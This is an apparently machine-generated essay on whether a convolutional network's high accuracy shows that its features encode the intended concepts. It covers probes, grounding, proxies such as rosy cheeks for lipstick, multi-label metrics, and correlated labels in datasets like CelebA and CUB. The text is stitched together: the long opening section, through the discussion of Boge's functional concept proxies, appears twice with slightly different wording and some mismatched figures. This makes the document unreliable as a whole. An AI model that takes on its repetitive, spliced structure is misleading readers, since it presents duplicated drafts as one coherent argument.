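# Does high task accuracy show that a network's internal features encode the intended concepts?

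## What it means for a convolutional feature to encode a concept

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns from examples to label images. It passes an image's pixels through layers of small numerical filters and produces a score for each label. Engineers train it on labelled images, adjusting the numbers in the filters until the scores agree with the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of labels it predicts correctly, on images not used in training. When accuracy is high, people often conclude that the network has learned the concepts behind the labels and that some feature inside it encodes each one. This conclusion may be right, but it combines several claims, and accuracy is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

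### From pixels to label scores

For example, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, trained a network to recognize attributes of faces. They used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labeled yes or no for 40 attributes, such as *wearing lipstick*, *smiling* and *black hair*. In this multi-label task, an image can have several attributes at once, and the network predicts whether each one is present. The network was AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers.

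A convolutional feature is a pattern of activation in one of a network's intermediate layers. A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Repeating this at every position gives a grid of activations called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembled the filter's pattern. A layer with a hundred filters produces a hundred feature maps, or channels. Filters in the next layer run over all of these maps together, so they can respond to arrangements of earlier patterns. Early filters respond to edges, and later ones perhaps to the curve of a lip. A feature can be a single channel's map or a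 weighted combination of channels.

The network pools its maps between some layers, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Pooling discards some information about where a pattern occurred but keeps the information that it occurred. The fully connected layers combine what remains into one number Y per label, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−Y)), turns Y into a score between 0 and 1. A score above one half means "present". The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a face can score high on both lipstick and smiling.

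Training penalises each label's error separately. For yes-or-no attributes, Zhang and colleagues use the penalty log(1 + exp(−Y·Y*)), where Y is the network's output and Y* is, for example, +1 for a face annotated with lipstick and −1 for one without. The penalty is close to zero when Y is large and has the right sign, and it grows when the sign is wrong. The formula doesn't refer to the lips, and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the annotations apply to the whole image and don't mark any region. The network can therefore use any pattern on the face that lowers the penalty.

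### Four claims that come apart

Someone who says that this network "has learned lipstick" may mean only that its output matches the lipstick label on new photographs. They may mean that lipstick is decodable from some layer, so that a separately trained classifier, called a probe, can recover it from that layer's activations. They may mean that the prediction relies on the feature, so that changing the feature changes the prediction. Or they may mean that the feature is grounded, meaning that it is driven by the part of the image a person would inspect to check the concept, in this case the lips. For any two of these claims, one can be true while the other is false.

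Whether a concept can be decoded from a network depends on the layer, so a claim of decodability is incomplete unless it names the layer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what different fields mean by "representation", cites CNNs trained only to name objects. A linear classifier can recover an object's pose from the middle layers of such a network, though not from its input or output layers, even though the network was given no pose labels. A network that answers correctly must hold the answer in readable form just before the output, but an early layer need not. Similarly, the signals leaving the retina carry an object's identity, but they need further processing before a linear classifier can extract it. *Leveraging Mid-Level Deep Representations For Predicting Face Attributes in the Wild* (2016) reports more accurate predictions of face attributes from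 middle layers than from the top ones.

A network can also predict the label correctly without relying on the property of interest. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) audited a benchmark on which networks infer a drone's intention from 16 frames of video. Its builders meant it to test sensitivity to motion, in particular how fast the drone approaches or recedes, and its published score is 71.56% (macro-F1, an average over classes that counts both misses and false alarms). Yet a classifier working from appearance scored 0.655, while one working from the drone's path across the frame scored only 0.408. The accuracy was consistent with the use of static cues and memory of particular flight programs, with no apparent need for sensitivity to motion. Su and Zhang rate their evidence on this last point as weak, because they never changed the velocity to see whether the predictions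 changed with it.

The lipstick label is an example of output without grounding. When Zhang and colleagues masked or replaced the mouth in two photographs, the network's lipstick score hardly changed, although its error rate on that label was a fairly low 8.1%.

A probe can decode information from a layer that the network does not use. Su and Zhang imagine a layer that holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and a classifier that outputs the sign of Z. A probe recovers M perfectly, but changing M never alters the output. A direction can also strongly affect the output but work poorly as a probe. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identifies such a direction in one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. Its effect on the output was 38 standard deviations above that of comparison directions of equal size. Used as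 a probe, the same direction distinguished two kinds of task with an accuracy of 0.540, close to chance, while random directions averaged 0.825. Qwen3-VL-8B is a language model and not a CNN, so this result shows only that a direction's effect on the output and its accuracy as a probe can differ in a trained network.

A probe can succeed on the wrong evidence as well. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a set of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A probe trained on these images to detect "basketball" may detect "orange" instead. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies networks that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe for it works on fresh data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without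 retraining, still works after someone alters the factors in the input on which the property depends. A probe that detects orange would pass the weak test but fail on a blue basketball.

A feature can also be grounded without being decodable. Suppose a feature measures how far the corners of the mouth depart from a straight line, whether up or down. It depends on exactly the right region, but a broad smile and a deep frown produce the same activation, so no decoder can recover *smiling* from it. Su and Zhang prove more generally that if M follows a standard normal distribution and a layer stores only M², no decoder can estimate M with a smaller mean squared error than a constant guess of zero.

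The remaining case is reliance without grounding. The standard example is a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by relying on the snow in the background, a feature that had nothing to do with the animal.

### What makes a concept the intended one

The intended concept is the property in the image that the people who wrote a label meant it to name. Training does not transmit this concept directly. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses Frege's distinction between a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning. Annotators apply a label because they know the meaning, but the network receives only part of the extension, such as some thousands of faces marked yes and others marked no. Many different properties may fit that part equally well. Pointing to a region of the image does not settle which property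 the network has found. Räz remarks that a CNN may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane.

Freiesleben sorts the cues a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the shape that defines each class, cues that people also use, such as shoelaces, reliable cues that people ignore, such as fine texture, or accidents of the dataset, such as the background. The shape is roughly the intended concept. The others are proxies, which are properties that co-occur with the intended concept and can stand in for it when predicting the label. An unintended cue is a shortcut when a network relies on it because it predicts the label in the available data.

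The line between encoding a concept and using a proxy for it is not always sharp. Zhang and colleagues concede that a network may identify lipstick by *rosy cheeks*, and that it is hard to call this definitely wrong, since the two are indirectly related through make-up. But the annotators were asking about lips, so a network that relies on cheeks is using a proxy, even if a sensible one, and will fail on a face with bare cheeks and red lips.

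The intended concept also gives a standard for judging when a feature is wrong. Baker and colleagues discuss the way people see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded identically to faces and outlets, it could be called a faultless detector of "faces or outlets". Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume that its task is to find faces. Similarly, a feature that responds to both lipstick and rosy cheeks misrepresents some faces only relative to the concept its label was meant to name. Philosophers disagree about how much the possibility of error matters. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from Harding, under which activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and they could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models*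 (2025) keeps similar versions of the first two criteria but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain why a system succeeds or fails. The dispute matters little to an auditor who already has a label, because the label supplies a standard of error.

### Concepts as abilities, and working proxies

Most writers on the subject tie concepts to what a system can do, which avoids the argument over whether a network without a mind can have concepts at all. Räz associates concepts with abilities and does not require consciousness. Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept: the part activates when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

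Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), turned a view of this kind, drawn from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, into four tests. They generated images of 18 invented classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. First, a network had to label the images correctly as those properties varied. Second, a single detector for a property such as "vertical" had to work on classes it had not been trained on. Third, removing one property from the activations had to leave the others detectable. Fourth, removing a property had to ruin the predictions that depended on it. Five networks scored about 98% on the first test and largely passed the second and third, but all five failed the fourth. With the layout apparently removed, they still distinguished classes that differed in layout far more often than chance. Taken at face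 value, this means that the properties were detectable in the activations but the networks used something else to make their predictions. However, as Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge, the removal method deletes only linear information, so the method may be responsible for the failure.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, declines to credit networks with concepts even on a modest definition. He takes concepts to be relatively stable, revisable representations that connect with other meaningful representations, and that explain success across many tasks. What networks develop, he argues, are functional concept proxies. Something inside a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks T if it plays the same causal roles as the concept would in every task within T, but fails to do so in some task outside T. (The proxy here is a piece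 of the network, whereas rosy cheeks are a proxy in the picture.)

Boge's main example is a network that generates images of rooms and landscapes. When researchers switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from its pictures, so the units played the role of a tree concept in that task. But the same network had units that produced greyish-violet smudges in its images. Nobody who understood what a bed is would learn to connect beds with smudges, and Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between patches of pixels. He finds it contrived to reply that the network has concepts but they are alien ones. He compares the case to a police officer who lets a fugitive pass because of a little make-up, where nobody would explain the mistake by saying the officer has alien concepts.

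The reply seems less contrived to me than it does to Boge, but which word we use hardly affects the practical point, which follows from his definition.

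## What it means for a convolutional feature to encode a concept

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns from examples to label images. It passes the pixels through a stack of layers, each made up of many small numerical filters, and produces a score for every label. Engineers train it on labelled images by adjusting the numbers in the filters until the scores agree with the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of labels it predicts correctly, on images not used in training. People commonly conclude from high accuracy that the network has learned the concepts behind the labels and that some feature inside it encodes each one. This conclusion may be right, but it combines several claims, and accuracy is much stronger evidence for some than for others.

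### From pixels to label scores

Networks that predict facial attributes are a convenient example. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) trained AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, on the CelebA dataset. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations such as *wearing lipstick*, *smiling* and *black hair*. The task is multi-label, meaning an image can have several labels at once, and the network predicts whether each is present or absent.

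A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Repeating this across the image produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the patch resembled the filter's pattern. A layer with a hundred filters produces a hundred maps, or channels. Each filter in the next layer runs over many of these maps together, so it can respond to arrangements of earlier patterns. Early filters respond to edges, and those in later layers perhaps to the curve of a lip. A convolutional feature is an activation pattern in one of these intermediate layers, either a single channel's feature map or a weighted combination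 of channels.

The network pools its maps between some layers, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Pooling loses some information about where a pattern occurred but retains that it occurred. The fully connected layers combine what remains into one number Y per label, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−Y)), turns that number into a score between 0 and 1. A score above one half means "present". The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a face can score high on both lipstick and smiling.

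Training penalises each label's error separately. For yes-or-no attributes, Zhang and colleagues give the penalty as log(1 + exp(−Y·Y*)), where Y is the network's output and Y* is the annotation, such as +1 for a face with lipstick and −1 for one without. The penalty is close to zero when Y is large and has the right sign, and it grows when the sign is wrong. The formula does not refer to the lips, and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the annotations apply to the whole image rather than to a region of it. The network can therefore learn any pattern anywhere on the face that lowers the penalty.

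### Four claims that come apart

The claim that this network "has learned lipstick" can mean four things, and for any two of them, one can be true without the other. It may mean only that the network's output matches the lipstick label on new photographs. It may mean that lipstick is decodable from some layer, so that a separately trained classifier, called a probe, can recover it from that layer's activations. It may mean that the prediction relies causally on the feature, so that changing the feature changes the prediction. Or it may mean that the feature is grounded, so that it responds to the part of the image a person would inspect to check the concept, in this case the lips.

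A concept can be decodable from a network's features even if the network was never trained to output it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what different fields mean by "representation", cites CNNs trained only to name objects. A linear classifier can recover an object's pose from the middle layers of such a network, though not from its input or output layers. Conversely, a network that answers correctly must hold the answer in readable form just before the output, but an early layer need not, much as the signals leaving the retina carry an object's identity in a form that a linear classifier cannot yet extract. A claim of decodability therefore means little unless it names the layer, and later layers are not always better. *Leveraging Mid-Level Deep Representations For Predicting Face Attributes in the Wild* (2016) reports more accurate predictions of face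 attributes from middle layers than from the top ones.

A network can also predict the correct label without any sign that it relies on the property of interest. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, audited a benchmark on which networks infer a drone's intention from 16 frames of video. The benchmark is meant to test sensitivity to motion, in particular to how fast the drone approaches or recedes, and its published score is 71.56% (macro-F1, an average over classes that counts both misses and false alarms). Yet a classifier using appearance scored 65.5%, while one using the drone's path across the frame scored only 40.8%, and the accuracy was consistent with reliance on static cues and memory of particular flight programs. Su and Zhang call their behavioural evidence weak because they never changed the velocity to see whether the predictions changed with it.

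The lipstick label is an example of output without grounding. When Zhang and colleagues masked or replaced the mouth in two photographs, the lipstick score hardly changed, even though the network's error rate on that label was fairly low, at 8.1%.

A probe can decode a property that later layers never use (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Su and Zhang give a minimal example, in which a layer holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and a classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe recovers M perfectly, but changing M never alters the output. Conversely, a direction in a trained model can have a strong effect under intervention yet work poorly as a probe. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identifies such a direction in one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. Intervening on it had a very strong effect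 (a z-score of 38 against 100 comparison directions of equal length). Used as a probe, it told two kinds of task apart with an accuracy of 0.540, close to chance, while random directions averaged 0.825. Qwen3-VL-8B is a language model, not a CNN, so this result shows only that decodability and reliance can differ in a trained model.

A probe can also succeed by using the wrong evidence. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a set of example images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A probe trained on these images to find "basketball" may have found "orange" instead. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns networks that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe for it works on fresh data of the same kind, and strongly decodable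 if the same probe, without retraining, still works after someone alters the factors in the input on which the property depends. A probe that found "orange" would pass the weak test but not the strong one, because it would miss a blue basketball.

A feature can be grounded in a concept even when the concept can't be decoded from it. Suppose a feature responds to how far the corners of the mouth depart from a straight line, whether up or down. Exactly the right region drives it, but a broad smile and a deep frown produce the same activation, so nobody can recover *smiling* from it. Su and Zhang prove the general version. If M follows a standard normal distribution and a layer stores only M², no decoder can estimate M with a smaller mean squared error than always guessing zero.

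The remaining case is reliance without grounding. The standard example is a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, a feature that had nothing to do with the animal.

### What makes a concept the intended one

The intended concept is the property in the image that the people who wrote a label meant it to name. Training does not transmit this concept directly. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses Frege's distinction between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its meaning. Annotators apply a label because they know the meaning. The network receives only part of the extension, in the form of many faces marked yes or no, and several different properties may fit that part equally well. Even pointing to a region of the image does not settle which property the network has found. Räz remarks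 that a CNN may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane.

Freiesleben sorts the cues a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. The network could use the shape that defines each class. It could also use cues that people use, such as shoelaces, reliable cues that people ignore, such as fine texture, or cues that happen to correlate with the class in the dataset, such as the background. The defining shape is more or less the intended concept. Shoelaces, texture and background are proxies, which are properties that co-occur with the intended concept and can stand in for it in predicting the label. A shortcut is an unintended cue that a network relies on because it predicts the label in the available data.

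The line between encoding a concept and using a proxy for it is not always sharp. Zhang and colleagues concede that a network may identify lipstick by *rosy cheeks*, and that this is hard to call definitely incorrect because the two are indirectly related. But the label refers to lips, so a network that relies on the cheeks alone is using a proxy, however sensible, and will fail on a face with pale cheeks and red lips.

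The intended concept also provides a standard for error. Baker and colleagues discuss how people see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded identically to faces and outlets, one could describe it as a faultless detector of "faces or outlets". Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume that its task is to find faces. Similarly, a feature that responds to both lipstick and rosy cheeks misrepresents some faces only relative to what its label was meant to pick out. Philosophers disagree on how much this matters. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from Harding, under which activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the model uses that information, and if they could misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps criteria similar to the first two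 but drops misrepresentation, on the ground that the bare fact of representing or misrepresenting does not explain why a system succeeds or fails. The dispute matters little to an auditor who already has a label, because the label supplies a standard of error.

### Concepts as abilities, and working proxies

Several writers tie concepts to what a system can do, which avoids the question of whether a network needs a mind to have them. Räz associates concepts with abilities and does not require consciousness. Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept: the part activates when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

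Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), turned a view of this kind, drawn from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, into four tests. They generated images of 18 invented classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. First, a network had to label the images correctly as those properties varied. Second, a single detector for a property such as "vertical" had to work on classes it had not been trained on. Third, removing one property from the activations had to leave the others detectable. Fourth, that removal had to ruin the predictions that depended on the removed property. The networks labelled about 98% of the images correctly, the detectors mostly worked on new classes, and removing one property mostly left the others detectable. But every network failed the fourth test. Even with the layout apparently removed,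 they still distinguished classes that differed in layout far more often than chance. Taken at face value, this means the properties were detectable in the activations but the predictions relied on something else. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that the removal method deletes only linear information, so the fault may lie with the method.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, declines to credit networks with concepts even on a modest definition. He takes concepts to be relatively stable, revisable representations that connect with other meaningful representations and that explain a system's successes. What networks develop, he argues, are functional concept proxies. Something inside a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks T if it plays the same causal roles as the concept would in every task within T, but fails to do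 so in some task outside T. (The proxy here is a piece of the network, whereas rosy cheeks are a proxy in the picture.)

Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures of scenes. When researchers switched off more and more of the units associated with trees, the trees dwindled, so those units played the role of a tree concept in that task. But the same network had units that put greyish-violet smudges into its pictures of bedrooms. A person would be unlikely to learn to connect beds with smudges, and Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between patches of pixels. He finds it contrived to reply that the network has concepts, only alien ones. He compares it to a police officer who lets a fugitive pass because of a little make-up. Nobody would explain that mistake by saying the officer has alien concepts.

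By this definition, a proxy and a concept play the same roles within T. A test set drawn from the same source as the training images lies within T, so even a perfect score on it cannot show whether a feature encodes the concept or the proxy.

### The argument from accuracy

People seldom write out the inference from score to feature. Freiesleben finds it widespread in machine learning in roughly this shape: networks now do tasks that only people could do, people do them with concepts, so the networks must have developed the same concepts and must store them somewhere. Räz considers a shorter version, on which networks would not generalise as well as they do if they failed to identify the concepts that matter for prediction. For the lipstick label the argument runs:

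1. The network predicts the lipstick label accurately on photographs outside its training set.
2. It could not do so without picking out lipstick itself.
3. So it picks out lipstick.
4. Whatever a CNN picks out, some convolutional feature encodes.
5. So some convolutional feature encodes lipstick.

The argument is valid, so any fault must lie in premises 1, 2 or 4. The score in premise 1 depends on the test images and the annotators. If lipstick appears alongside the same other features in the test photographs as in the training photographs, a network that relies on one of those features will do well on both. This is why Zhang and colleagues deny that high accuracy on such images can prove that a network's representations are correct. The annotators may also have marked a generally made-up look rather than lipstick itself.

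The argument depends most on premise 2, which is also the most doubtful premise. Engineers routinely reuse the layers of a trained network for a new task and get excellent results from little data, which would be hard to explain if the features were accidents of the first dataset. But a feature can be robust without being the intended one, as the texture of sweaters shows. Noise too faint for people to notice can also change a classifier's answer from panda to gibbon, so at least some of its features are not the ones people use. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a network has learned the concept that a particular label names.

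Premise 4 depends on what "encodes" means. Su and Zhang use a weak definition, on which a layer encodes a property if the two share more than some minimal amount of information. This makes the premise nearly trivial, because the network computes its output from earlier layers, so those layers and the raw pixels must already contain any information the output has about lipstick. Even a feature that responds only to rosy cheeks encodes lipstick in this sense, because the two co-occur. Someone judging the network needs a stronger definition, which requires that lipstick be decodable from the feature even when the things that usually accompany it are absent, that the network use the feature, and that the feature respond to the lips themselves. Each condition needs its own evidence. Neuroscientists face the same problem with neurons. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*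 (2024) finds that few studies cover every aspect of representation and that only a combination of several kinds of evidence is strong.

Accuracy also doesn't determine how a network arranges its classes internally. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks that classify handwritten digits almost equally well, some trained in the standard way and some with dropout, which switches off random units during training. A decoder predicted which digit each output unit stood for, using only the unit's relations to the other units. It was right for about 25% of the units in the standard networks and 75% in those trained with dropout, compared with 10% for guessing.

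## What a multi-label accuracy figure rules out

A reader can rule out some explanations of a network's success from its accuracy score alone. For example, the network might be answering "absent" for every label, or detecting an object that usually appears with the labeled object. Whether the score rules these out depends on the scoring method and on which objects tend to appear together in the images.

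### Four ways to count correct answers

On a test set with n images and L labels, the network gives n × L yes-or-no answers. Per-label accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, either for one label or averaged over all of them. Exact-match accuracy counts an image only if all L of its answers are right. Both are called "accuracy". According to scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the library's accuracy function returns the exact-match figure for multi-label data. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification Performance* (2025) reports a text classifier with a per-label accuracy of about 97% and an exact-match accuracy of about 31%. The per-label figure is high largely because most labels are absent from most texts.

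The other two measures are average precision and balanced accuracy. Both use recall, the share of images with the label that the network marks "present". Average precision also uses precision, the share of images marked "present" that have the label. It is calculated from the network's scores for one label instead of its yes-or-no answers. As the threshold for "present" is lowered step by step, each step n gives a recall R_n and a precision P_n, and average precision is the sum of (R_n − R_{n−1})·P_n over all steps. Ranking every image with the label above every image without it gives 1, and random scores give roughly the share of images that have the label. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of images without the label that the network marks "absent", so a network that gives the same answer for every image gets 50%.

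Per-label accuracy can hide failures on rare labels. If a label is present in 1% of images, a network that never reports it is still 99% accurate on that label. Exact match can hide the failure too, because missing the label lowers the score by at most one percentage point. Balanced accuracy and average precision make the failure visible. Balanced accuracy for the label falls to 50%, and average precision falls to about 0.01 if the network's scores for the label are uninformative. Both measures have to be checked for each label, since an average over forty labels can hide one low value.

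Face attributes show the size of the effect. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) tests a 50-layer CNN on 10,458 frontal photographs from CelebA and reports the network's miss and false-alarm rates for all 40 attributes. The accuracies in this table are calculated from those rates, assuming each attribute is as common in the test photographs as in the training data.

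| Attribute | Share of faces | Constant answer | Network's accuracy | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 47.0% | 53.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 93.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Big lips | 24.1% | 75.9% | 78.5% | 34.9% | 63.7% |
| Narrow eyes | 11.6% | 88.4% | 90.3% | 32.1% | 65.0% |
| Mustache | 4.1% | 95.9% | 96.9% | 49.5% | 74.2% |

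The network misses half of the moustaches, yet its accuracy is higher for the moustache attribute than for lipstick. Zhang, Bieri and Günther also trained a version that gave extra weight to each attribute's rarer value. It missed only 3.4% of the moustaches, but it wrongly reported one on 8.1% of the other faces, up from 1.1%. Balanced accuracy rose to about 94%, while plain accuracy fell to about 92%, which is worse than never reporting a moustache. Anyone choosing between the two networks by plain accuracy would therefore have picked the first, even though it misses far more moustaches.

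### A network that sees only the companion

Balanced accuracy and average precision correct for the rarity of a label, but they correct much less for a network's reliance on a proxy. In an invented set of 1,000 photographs of rooms, 100 contain a keyboard. A monitor appears in 90% of the photographs with a keyboard and in 5% of the rest. Suppose a network detects monitors perfectly, has learned nothing about keyboards, and answers "keyboard" whenever it finds a monitor.

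| | Monitor visible | No monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard present | 90 images, all correct | 10 images, all missed |
| Keyboard absent | 45 images, all false alarms | 855 images, all correct |

The network classifies 90 + 855 = 945 photographs correctly, an accuracy of 94.5%. Always answering "absent" would give 90%. The network's recall is 90%. It marks 135 photographs "present", and 90 of them have keyboards, so its precision is two-thirds. Its balanced accuracy is (90% + 95%)/2 = 92.5%, far higher than the face network's on moustaches. Its average precision is lower, at 0.61, but about six times what random scores would give.

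Now suppose that *keyboard* is one of twenty labels and that the network is 98% accurate on each of the other nineteen. With the monitor detector's 94.5% on *keyboard*, the average is (94.5 + 19 × 98)/20, or about 97.8%. A flawless keyboard detector would raise it to 98.1%. Exact match also barely distinguishes the two detectors. If errors on different labels are independent, it is about 64% with the monitor detector and 68% with the flawless one.

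The failure is visible only in the table's off-diagonal cells. Recall is zero on the ten photographs that show a keyboard without a monitor.

### When a score excludes a proxy

Let a be a proxy's agreement with the label, the share of test images in which both are present or both are absent. For the monitor in the table, a is 94.5%. A network that reports the label exactly when a monitor is present therefore has an accuracy of a. A network with a higher accuracy, A, on the same images must answer differently from that one on at least A − a of them. At 97%, that would be at least 25 of the 1,000 photographs, and the presence of a monitor can't explain those differences.

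So accuracy above a proxy's rate of agreement with the label rules out reliance on that proxy alone, on that data. If the proxy is weak, a network that detects only the proxy could do better by always giving the same answer, so accuracy must exceed the larger of the agreement rate and the share of the more common answer. (For a cue that signals the label's absence, opposite values count as agreement.) A narrow margin calls for some caution, because a network that detects monitors imperfectly may make mistakes that happen to match the label.

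The rule does not exclude a mixture of cues. Suppose that all 90 monitors with keyboards stand on desks, as do five of the 45 monitors without keyboards, and that the other 40 hang on walls. Suppose also that desks appear in 100 of the 855 photographs with neither object, and in none of the ten with a keyboard but no monitor. The presence of a desk then matches the keyboard label in only 88.5% of the photographs. But a network that outputs "keyboard" when it detects both a monitor and a desk is 98.5% accurate, much better than either cue alone, even though it does not detect keyboards.

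The rule also does not exclude a proxy that nobody has listed, because calculating the agreement figure *a* requires knowing where the proxy appears. An annotated proxy may also carry more information than its yes-or-no label. For example, office monitors look different from televisions, so a network that can tell them apart will exceed the agreement figure for *monitor* without using the keys.

Failing to beat the figure doesn't show that a network lacks the concept, either. A network that recognizes real keyboards but misses 60 of the 100, with no false positives, is 94.0% accurate, slightly below the monitor detector.

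### Test sets that share the training bias

Overall accuracy is an average over the four cells of the table, weighted by how many images fall in each. Engineers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, so the weights are nearly the same in both sets. Photographs that contain only one of the two objects, keyboard or monitor, make up 5.5% of each set. Collecting ten times as many test images in the same way would only make the 94.5% figure more precise.

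Testing on held-out images is a good way to detect a network that has memorized accidental details of its training images. But keyboards and monitors are linked in the held-out images too, so the test doesn't expose a network that predicts one from the other. If monitors appeared in half of the test photographs with keyboards and half of those without, that network would be right 50% of the time.

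Training the network again from a different random start doesn't show whether it learned the intended concepts either. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five networks on the same bird attributes and found that they agreed on 95.7% of their yes-or-no answers, but networks that had all learned the same proxy would agree just as well.

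Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, demonstrated the problem under controlled conditions. They generated sets of 10,000 scenes, each containing two to four objects, and used six shapes as the labels. In one set, the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) tended to appear together, with a correlation of 0.89. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means that the two labels always match. The keyboards and monitors above have a correlation of about 0.75. After the network was trained on half of the images, its accuracy looked normal on a test set with the same correlation, but it classified icospheres poorly in scenes where the shapes appeared independently.

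With all the training images, accuracy on icospheres began to fall only at correlations of about 0.9 or more. With fewer images, it began to fall at lower correlations. This suggests that accuracy depends partly on the absolute number of exceptions in the training set. Consistent with this, giving the exceptions extra weight in training raised accuracy on icospheres from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

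Heidemann and colleagues then perfectly correlated the labels in each of the fifteen pairs of shapes, one pair at a time. Sometimes the network learned one shape and neglected the other. With torus and icosphere paired, it scored 99.5% on the torus and 43.1% on the icosphere in independent scenes. With cube and sphere paired, it learned both badly, scoring 66.1% on cubes and 78.4% on spheres. In a multi-label network, a correlation between two labels can also spoil the features for a third. Pairing cubes with cones lowered accuracy on cylinders to 80.7%, and most of that loss disappeared when each shape had its own network.

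### Correlated labels in real datasets

Researchers had measured the effect in ordinary photographs before this. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, studied COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes with 171 categories. For a category b and a possible companion z, they computed this ratio on images held back from training:

bias(b, z) = (mean score for b where b and z both appear) / (mean score for b where b appears without z)

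They kept the 20 categories with the highest ratios among frequent companions. For these deliberately chosen worst cases, a standard classifier had a mean average precision of 66.2 (out of 100) when the companion was present and 24.5 when it was absent. Part of the gap may also come from the metric, since average precision tends to fall as positives become rarer, and images without the companion can be very rare. COCO-Stuff, for example, has 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one. The selection of categories seems stable, since a reproduction, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), arrived at 18 of the same 20.

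Heidemann and colleagues studied correlations between labels in two datasets that researchers use for named visual concepts. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and they used 112 of its attributes. GTSRB has about 50,000 images of 43 types of German traffic sign, which they annotated with 43 colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. In CUB, the strongest correlations were between the same colour on neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. In GTSRB, the octagonal shape correlated with the word "stop". Contradictory labels, such as *small* and *medium* for a bird's size, had strong negative correlations.

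For each pair of labels, they split the test images into dependent ones, where both labels are present or both absent, and independent ones, where only one is present, and compared balanced accuracy on the two groups. The monitor detector would score 100% on the dependent images and 0% on the independent ones. The CUB networks averaged between 80% and 100% on both groups. But their accuracy on the independent images fell as the correlation between labels rose, and the gap between the groups was widest for correlations near 1 and −1. Of the 5,095 CUB pairs they plotted, 119 had a correlation above 0.6.

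The GTSRB results supported the same conclusion, but with much less evidence, since only 18 of the 903 pairs had at least one image in each of the four cells. One of those pairs also shows that the comparison can miss a problem. The network recognized the number 1 about equally well in both groups, but erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed its score. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the network relied on other features, or on combinations that a correlation between two labels doesn't capture.

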